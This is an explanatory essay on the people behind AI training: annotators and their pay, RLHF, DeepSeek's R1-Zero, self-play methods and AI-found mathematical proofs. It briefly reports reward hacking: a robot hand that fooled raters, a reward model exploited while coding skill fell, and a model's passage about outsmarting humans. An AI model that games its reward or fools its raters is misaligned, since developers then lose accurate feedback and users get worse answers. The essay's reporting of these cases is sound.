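If an answer scores 1.5, the chatbot has become 20 times as likely to write it as before, and the developers have set β to 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 times the natural log of 20, or about 0.3, and the reward is about 1.2. Developers need a penalty like this because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a chatbot that trains against it for long enough may learn to write answers that score well but that nobody would like.

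Even a perfect imitation would reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the annotators could not see the difference. The same can happen with text. In another study Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A chatbot will also learn to sound confident if annotators reward answers for it.

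### Forty contractors and InstructGPT

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3 and described in 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured, among other things, how well applicants recognised sensitive or harmful content and how often their labels matched the researchers'.

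The contractors wrote some of the prompts, but most came from OpenAI's customers, who had seen a notice that the company might use their data for training. The prompts went to three uses:

| Use | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to imitate good answers | About 13,000 | A complete answer to each prompt |
| Training the reward model | About 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
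| Practice against the reward model | About 31,000 | Nothing |

Ranking answers is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so 33,000 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. In the stage shown in the third row, nobody judged the answers during training, so someone who watched only that stage would see a program practising on its own.

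Unlike ImageNet's labels, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each made by only one contractor, because using more would have cost too much. When Ouyang and colleagues had several contractors judge the same answers, the contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. The researchers had selected people who agreed with them, but a second group, hired from the same companies without a screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. The contractors evidently shared much of their taste without being selected for it. Still, on roughly a quarter of the judgements, the "preferred" answer depended on which contractor got the task.

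The researchers also wrote detailed guidelines for the contractors and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Some of their choices seem to have affected the finished model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced a paragraph saying that nobody can accurately predict the result, which depends on factors such as the cannonball's weight and what the pumpkin is made of. In fact, the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such answers came partly from their own guidelines, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors would then have favoured answers that hedged, and training on their ratings would have led the reward model to score those answers highly.

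Ouyang and colleagues also had to decide what should come first when a user asked for something harmful. During training they told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation the researchers ranked truthfulness and harmlessness higher. The resulting model usually followed instructions, even when that could cause harm. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic. Whether a chatbot refuses a request therefore depends heavily on what its makers ask annotators to reward, though the researchers did not train a second model with the opposite priority to measure the effect.

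Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source.

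Better prompts reduced that advantage without any ratings. When the researchers put a well-chosen introduction before each prompt to GPT-3, InstructGPT's share of wins over it fell to 71%. Two of the researchers had competed to find the introduction, with an hour each to write their best attempts.

Contractors supplied the preferences used to train InstructGPT and also judged the result, so the evaluation may seem circular. The second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT about as strongly, which eases that concern. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the test does not establish that people in general would agree.

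Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly English-speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and do not claim that these were the right people to ask. They write that they and the customers who supplied the prompts also influenced the model. According to Casper and colleagues, about half the contractors were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34.

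### What companies disclose about their raters

OpenAI had gone further in an earlier paper on the same technique, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which its researchers thanked their contractors by name for data that was "essential for training the models". Anthropic also published some details about its raters in 2022. Casper and colleagues report that 68% of the people it hired to rate answers were white, from an initial pool that was 82% white. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lodoen and Orchard report that Anthropic's annotators agreed 63% of the time.

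AI companies have disclosed less about their suppliers. OpenAI did not name the companies it outsourced to, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta declined to say which annotation services they used, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO. Silva compiled a list from news reports, union statements and company publications, and found at least 30 suppliers working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, though she expects the list to be incomplete.

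Users also rate chatbots' answers. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen that shows two answers for the user to choose between, and presume that OpenAI uses the choices to train reward models. Staff or contractors may also read what users type. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models.

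### Labelling abusive text in Kenya

OpenAI also needed simpler labels. GPT-3 had learned from much unpleasant text and was liable to produce violent, sexist or racist remarks, so the company built a detector to catch such text before it reached users and to help remove it from future training data. The detector was trained by ordinary supervised learning, in which people read passages and marked the ones that contained sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. Popular accounts often confuse this work with RLHF.

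Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found out who these people were. Around three dozen employees of Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, did the work in Kenya from November 2021. Perrigo, a correspondent for *TIME*, read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed parts of the account:

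| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; some could get only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

The gap in workload matters as much as the gap in pay. A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has about two minutes for each, while one who reads 70 has nearly eight. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail. The payslips make the lower pay figures hard to dismiss, and Sama would not say which jobs earned amounts near the top of its range. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

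OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI confirmed that the work had contributed to ChatGPT. It said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

One worker told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading about a sexual assault on an animal in front of a child. "That was torture," he said, and by Friday a week of thinking about such passages had left him disturbed. All four workers described mental scars. The work also required judgement. One employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if the rape victim later seemed to consent, but the document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

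Sama ended the contracts eight months early, in February 2022. It said it did so because OpenAI had separately requested images, some in illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never meant to collect images of child abuse. Managers told staff that the company didn't want to expose them to such material again. Most moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs. "For us, it was a way to provide for our families," one said. The jobs evidently mattered to the workers despite the low pay, which is a good reason to ask for better conditions and not simply for the work to stop. Kenyan workers have since formed the Data Labelers Association, but they were still underpaid in March 2026, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026).

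### Rating answers for Google

Google's raters, many of them in the United States, also work through suppliers. In 2023, raters at Appen, an Australian company, earned $14 to $14.50 an hour and could work no more than 29 hours a week, which left them without health insurance or sick leave. "We get paid less than your average fast food worker," the rater Ed Stackhouse told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023). Others said they needed to work from home for health or family reasons and were glad they could. Google replied that its suppliers set pay and benefits.

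That pay was already an improvement. Silva writes that raters at Appen had earned $10 an hour until they complained and organised with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union. The following year Google ended its contract with Appen, a contract that had brought in about 30% of the supplier's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient. The sequence suggests how much a client can influence conditions that it describes as its supplier's business, though it does not prove that the raters lost their work because of the raise.

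The job grew harder as Google hurried to compete with ChatGPT. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, describes contractors rushing to review answers from Bard, Google's first chatbot. OSNews, citing the same investigation, reports that some had only three minutes to check an answer and that people without relevant expertise were judging answers about medication doses and state laws. Such an annotator can easily tell whether an answer is clear and polite but has little chance of telling whether the dose is right. A chatbot trained on these ratings is therefore likely to learn clarity and politeness more reliably than accuracy.

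For Gemini, Bard's successor, Google hired GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Its "super raters", who included writers and teachers, scored and rewrote answers and started at $28 to $32 an hour, according to Outlook Business. Colleagues hired through staffing agencies got $18 to $22, according to Particle News, consistent with The Nation's (2025) estimate that they earned about two-thirds as much. Levario, who led a team of super raters, was classified as temporary for a year and had no paid holidays. He told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues were working on a product "so valuable to Google" and faced intimidation or dismissal when they asked for better conditions.

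GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters in 2025. Goreja (2025) reports that some of them feared they had trained the systems that replaced them. According to internal documents described by Particle News, the company was trying to automate rating with data the raters had produced. Google replied that these people worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, "not Alphabet", Google's parent company (quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, 2025).

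### Work from general-purpose platforms

Many raters find work on platforms that serve several AI companies. One of the largest is Mercor, which says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who had moved from journalism into content marketing and then lost her job because of ChatGPT. An AI interviewer named Melvin assessed her, and she agreed to install monitoring software on her computer.

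On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of what made those answers ideal. Nobody told her which company the work was for. She enjoyed it and the pay was good, but the project stopped after two days and never resumed, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. A few days later, at half past six on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her another project, with the induction due to start 45 minutes after she signed. This time she rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, and she kept working until she had to sleep.

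Her colleagues are often in a similar position. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find a first job. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers also write grading criteria and test tasks, often for much higher fees.

Advertised pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from the platforms' own listings, covered 3,988 open jobs with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For American applicants in law, medicine and finance, rates ran from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These figures are offers of hourly pay, and a high rate is worth little to a contractor whose project ends after two days.

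The best recent evidence on what American workers earn comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which a union, AWU-CWA, and a campaign group, TechEquity, surveyed 160 people and conducted 15 interviews between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Three unpaid hours a week would lower the median worker's effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight hours, which a quarter of respondents exceeded, would lower it to under $12.

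Among respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had not had enough training, and more than half of those working to a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. One respondent, who evaluated AI writing at GlobalLogic, wrote, "I am treated like a robot." Another contractor there had gone back to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job, and said that some colleagues need this kind of work because of a condition or disability.

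AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited survey respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and some respondents had only rated search results or moderated content. The survey's percentages therefore don't necessarily apply to all chatbot raters. But the wage it found is close to what NPR reported for Appen, and unpaid waiting and hurried tasks appear in accounts of work at several employers. Conditions elsewhere may well be worse. Silva cites research by Fairwork that found crowdworkers in poorer countries fare substantially worse than those in richer ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client. Appen and Scale AI told her that their contributors now earn at least the local minimum wage.

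### A small share of the data

These models learned most of what they can do from pretraining, not from contractors. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words in pretraining. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. If each prompt had come with nine answers of 200 words, they would have read about 60 million words, less than a thousandth as many. The two main rounds of fine-tuning used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. InstructGPT's French and programming also came from pretraining. It could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, though over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and little of it was code.

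A small amount of human judgement had a large effect on how the model used what it had learned. Before fine-tuning, the model responded to a request for a story with more assignments. Afterwards it wrote a story, even in a language that the contractors hardly used. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more for helpfulness than making the model a hundred times larger. A fair summary is that pretraining supplied most of the knowledge and skill, while the contractors and the people who instructed them largely determined how long, cautious and polite the answers were, and whether the model complied at all.

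The people who wrote the pretraining text made the larger contribution by volume, and most got nothing for it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would have cost to pay them. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute, without pausing to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words would cost a little over $2, and a trillion would cost about $2.1 billion. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimate that the text would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, and even more for DeepSeek-V3.

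Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method values the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. Their own paper would have taken about two hours to write at the speed they assume, and they say it took considerably longer.

The estimate may also be too high. It ignores quality, pricing a page of spam the same as a page of a textbook. Nor would anyone commission a trillion words at that price. A company that had to pay would use far less text, or license existing text, as some have done in deals with publishers and social media platforms. The figure therefore measures how much human writing a model draws on, not what anyone owes. The amount of work is still striking, because even a typist who never stopped to think would need more than 500 million hours to type a trillion words.

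## Training with AI feedback and automatic checks

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and raters often disagree. Developers have therefore tried to get the training signal from computers. In AI feedback, a model rates answers by following instructions that people wrote. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a piece of code. Many of these methods have names beginning with "self-" or ending in "Zero", but they leave different parts of the work to people.

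### Models that write tasks and ratings

Self-Instruct, from 2022, automated the writing of training examples. Researchers wrote a set of seed tasks, and a language model used these as examples to produce many more, with answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced the same year, automated some of the ratings. People wrote a list of principles, and the model used them to criticise and revise its answers and to pick the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness.

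*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a later use of AI feedback. The developers showed an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, a request and two answers. They instructed it to write its own answer first, then compare the two it had been shown for helpfulness, relevance and concision, and choose one of five verdicts. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that their position would not sway the result. The developers averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model. No annotator had to compare the answers, but people had written the requests and defined "helpful" in the instructions.

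The reward model was easy to exploit. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

### How R1-Zero learned

For its best-known experiment, DeepSeek did without reward models altogether. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) from web pages and e-books. It then trained this model by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The procedure was:

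1. The model receives a question, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. It writes 16 responses.
3. A program gives each response one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format.
4. Training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

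advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. The rewards for correctness average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The program doesn't check whether the reasoning makes sense.

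People wrote most of the questions. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them computer-generated. These add up to 80,000, but the reported length of the training implies about 208,000. Each mathematics problem came with a reference answer, which is a label in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek left out problems that ask for a proof because proofs are hard to check automatically.

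A little human work supported a great deal of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses to each question, so the program scored about 5.3 million responses. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. This training included no worked solutions, so the model had to learn by trial and error which ways of reasoning led to right answers.

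DeepSeek's claim to have managed without "human-labeled reasoning trajectories" is therefore accurate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction for scientists, makes the broader claim that R1-Zero was built "without any supervised data". That is true if "supervised data" means worked examples to imitate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody supplied the answers, which is false.

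### "Self-evolution" and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek described the training itself in stronger terms, writing of the model's "self-evolution" and of a model that "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies" once it has the right incentives. The responses grew longer during training, which DeepSeek attributed "solely" to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But DeepSeek also reported that its engineers doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 steps, and that both response length and performance then jumped.

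The most famous evidence of self-evolution is a response to an algebra problem. Partway through, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started checking its work. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The higher length limit may have contributed, since a longer response has more room for rechecking.

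Other researchers soon looked for the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from, which had had no reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested it on 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in a fair number of its responses. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. The habit may have come from the pretraining data. According to an appendix to DeepSeek's own paper, that data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

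*SRPO* (2025), by contrast, reports a similar experiment in which checking and backtracking were rare early in training and gradually increased later. Reinforcement learning can clearly make such behaviour more frequent but may not be able to start it.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracing the word "wait" through the training of many models. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models took up "wait". By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning adopted it. In OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of its training, the word became common during a late phase of pretraining that included such examples. Reinforcement learning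 then more than doubled its frequency.

The "aha moment" is therefore poor evidence that R1-Zero taught itself to reflect. The same study gives better evidence that a model can learn from automatic checks, since 17 of the 18 models improved without picking up the habit of reflecting. Some of these gains are inflated. The largest was from 10.8% to 91.4%, but that model started so low partly because the prompt did not suit it.

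### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek brought back annotators to rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their rewrites to produce thousands more, and people checked the results. Later stages used about 800,000 training examples, mostly reasoning that a model had generated and a program or another model had checked. DeepSeek also trained a safety reward model on 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and added a reward for keeping to one language.

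| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers, judged by a model) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages mainly improved abilities that R1-Zero's automatic checks had not measured. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and writing answers people would like, but no better overall at mathematics and science. R1 also had more reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show how much the annotators contributed.

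DeepSeek also chose some of R1's apparent personality. It preferred first-person reasoning because users found it more engaging, and R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero. In the appendix, DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than autonomous problem-solving. People who read only the main text will see the term "self-evolution" but not this warning.

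### Absolute Zero and its successors

R1-Zero still needed questions. According to *LongZero* (2026), some later researchers kept the questions but dropped the answers, for instance by treating a model's most common answer as the right one. Others had the model write the questions too.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took the second route. One model sets programming tasks and solves them. Each task has three parts: a program, an input and an output. For example, the model might propose a program that doubles a number and adds 1, with the input 3. Python, an ordinary programming language, runs the program and returns 7. The model then works out one part from the others. It predicts the output, finds an input that gives 7, or writes a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the result.

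The reward for setting a task depends on how often the model solves it:

reward for the task = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75, and if seven succeed, it is 0.125. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the task, so the model learns to set tasks that are hard but possible.

This training raised the average score of a model already trained on code from 40.2 to 50.4 on programming and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-selected questions averaged 48.6, although it scored slightly higher in mathematics, at 41.6 against 39.1. Zhao and colleagues had used no mathematics problems, so the rise in the mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1 is impressive.

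The researchers describe the method as learning "entirely without human intervention". But people supplied the pretrained model, the three types of task, the instructions for proposing them and the formula for the reward. They also wrote filters to reject programs that have errors, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model only to solve tasks, not to set better ones. Its average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method and 39.8 before training. Learning to set better tasks therefore accounted for only a small part of the gain.

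One version of the model also produced a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

Absolute Zero is self-taught in the sense that Python computed the right answers during this stage, so nobody had to supply them. The model also chose individual tasks, which brings it closer than AlphaGo Zero to choosing its own goal. But people had already decided what kind of task counted and what made a task worth setting.

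According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, recent methods generally reduce their reliance on one source of human design at a time. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where Python can't check the answers, but still describes strict filtering of the generated data as essential. In *J-Zero* (2026), the model sets and solves the tasks and also acts as judge.

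*Explorer-Zero* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with human work. It trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. An agent trained on tasks it had generated completed 59.67% of the test tasks, slightly fewer than the 62.65% completed by an agent trained on tasks prepared by people. People had also built the apps in which both agents were trained.

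The most radical attempt, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), replaces the pretrained model with two networks whose weights start out random. One writes small programs for a very simple computer, and the other learns to predict their output. Neither trains on human text, yet with more computing power the second network became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music. It improved much faster than a network trained on randomly chosen programs, so the learned choice of programs mattered here.

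Even so, people had to decide what makes a program worth learning from. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would not work, because random noise is extremely hard to predict and teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues tried several rewards before settling on one that favours programs in line with what the second network has recently been learning. They also used real text and DNA to tune the settings, though not to train the networks. The result is an early proof of concept that predicts data and is far from a chatbot, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a model can learn useful patterns only from material people have written or selected.

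### Specialists who write the tests

Software was the first large field to benefit from automatic checks, because a computer can run a program to see whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have responded by paying professionals to create tests by writing problems, model answers and rubrics (lists of grading criteria).

A lawyer might write a rubric like this for a request to review a contract (the example is invented):

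| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Notices that the contract has no termination clause | 5 |
| Identifies which country's law applies | 3 |
| Explains the risk in language a client would understand | 2 |

A model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers. If an answer meets the first and third criteria, it scores 7 out of 10, and training can use 0.7 as the reward. The lawyer doesn't rate those answers herself, but her view of what matters in a contract affects every score. If she forgets a criterion, training doesn't reward answers for meeting it.

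To practise office work, agents need simulated workplaces with software, plausible files, a task and some way to tell whether they have completed it. The job board AITraining.jobs has a separate category for work on such environments (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*).

On 5 December 2026 AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 openings for all kinds of AI training work, drawn from 60 platforms. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour, and most rates were between $35 and $150. Specialists can get much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites an advertisement offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. For a typical kind of work open to Americans, AITraining.jobs found that the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. The median advertised rate is more than three times the $15 an hour that American data workers reported earning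 in the 2025 union survey.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for spending on this work. 凤凰网 estimates that the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor, the platform that hired Katya, as a recruitment service in 2023. It changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for experts to produce training data. By 2025 it was worth $10 billion.

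This demand suggests that people still teach models, but have moved from rating individual answers to writing tests that a computer can apply many times. DeepSeek similarly concluded that large-scale annotation mattered less in its own work than hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. It still used human annotation for tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable check.

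### Proofs that nobody could have labelled

The best evidence that models are surpassing the people who train them comes from mathematics. In 2026, models solved problems whose answers nobody knew, so no annotator could have supplied them.

One of these problems is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes such as cubes and their relatives in higher dimensions. Going from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner takes three steps along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the number of steps between two corners never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that breaks this limit by about 5%. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that researchers then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows longer routes if some polynomial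 in the same two numbers limits their length. Experts disagreed about whether it was true.

In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai organised an open online collaboration to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but it did not succeed. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models. On the same day it released an answer to the problem from Kalai's other collaboration, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The disproof has passed Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

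In another case, annotators who went by expert opinion would probably have marked a correct answer as a mistake. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model found better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

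The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to check by hand, at least in part. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one set of coordinates into another. If such a formula scales volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, the conjecture implies that it never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces:

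first coordinate = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second coordinate = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third coordinate = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both end up at (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this, and the claim about volume takes only routine algebra to check. But mathematicians had failed to find such a formula since 1939. When an answer is this much easier to check than to find, a model can go beyond what its teachers know and still get dependable feedback on whether it is right.

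Even when a program such as Lean checks proofs automatically, people built the checker and chose the goal. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, which people wrote. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. If the formal definition of a polytope were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

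People also pick the problems and often help the model along. In the announcement, Alpöge thanks a friend "for asking about it". The prompt OpenAI published for one of its proofs instructed the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. Faisal reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do for the Hirsch disproof or how much its researchers steered the work. OpenAI also has a Lean-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up that problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies this.

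The reply is right that people still choose the goals and tests, but this does not show that they still supply the answers. Someone who writes a checker has not marked the millions of responses it later scores, and nobody told the model which formula would refute the Jacobian conjecture. Where a reliable check is easy to run, human supervision per answer has shrunk to almost nothing.

However, these results do not show how the models were trained, and companies still buy human answers even in mathematics. In *Mathematics Domain Expert*, a part-time job advertisement on jobRxiv, Mercor seeks senior mathematicians to write "reference solutions and proofs that define what 'correct' looks like".

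## How wording, contracts and platforms keep annotators out of view

Mercor's advertisement describes the work plainly because it is addressed to potential workers. Descriptions written for other readers often leave the workers out. Better wording would sometimes fix this, but contracts, secrecy rules and software also separate AI companies from the people who label their data, so even a careful writer may have nothing more to report. Wording mainly affects whether readers learn that people took part at all, while the way companies organise the work affects whether anyone can find out who those people were, where they lived and what they earned. The way the work is organised is probably harder to change than the wording.

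### Sentences without people

A reflexive verb can leave the teacher out of a sentence. "The computer taught itself" makes the machine both teacher and pupil. When Sejnowski introduced NETtalk as a computer that had taught itself overnight, he left out the people who had transcribed a child's speech.

The passive is milder, because "the model was trained" only omits who trained it. On a page about its training data, Meta explains that it mostly uses unlabelled data, then begins a sentence with "Where labels are applied to the data". *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta hires outside contractors to read people's conversations with its chatbot. For their share of the work, Meta could have written "Where contractors label the data".

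Nouns can leave people out without any verb. "Preference data" sounds like a material, but it consists of choices that people made one at a time. Google used several such nouns to describe how it trained Gemini 2.5 after the pretraining stage, in answers that appear in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models). Giving each step a subject produces something like this:

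| Google's words | The same step with a subject |
|---|---|
| "paired instructions and responses" | People or models wrote requests and answers, and people revised some of the answers |
| "vetted" | People, or programs they had set up, checked these examples and rejected the bad ones |
| "human preference" | Raters read several answers from the model and marked the better ones |
| "tool-use data" | People or models produced examples of how to use tools such as a search engine |

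Reporting on Google's suppliers allows a more specific version of the announcement. If Google used the suppliers' work in the usual way, it could have written: "Writers and teachers at GlobalLogic, among others, scored and rewrote Gemini's answers. We trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers and to produce more answers like those that scored well."

The table uses the phrase "people or models" because Google also generates some training examples with its own models. Only Google knows the proportions, and its answers do not reveal them. The word "data" covers both a teacher's corrections and a program's output, and better grammar could not show how much of each there was.

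A sentence with an active verb can still misstate who did the work. If ImageNet's creators had written "we labelled 14 million images", they would have credited the wrong people. The passive also isn't good evidence that a writer wanted to hide anybody, because scientists use it habitually, and "the model was trained" leaves out the researchers as well as the annotators.

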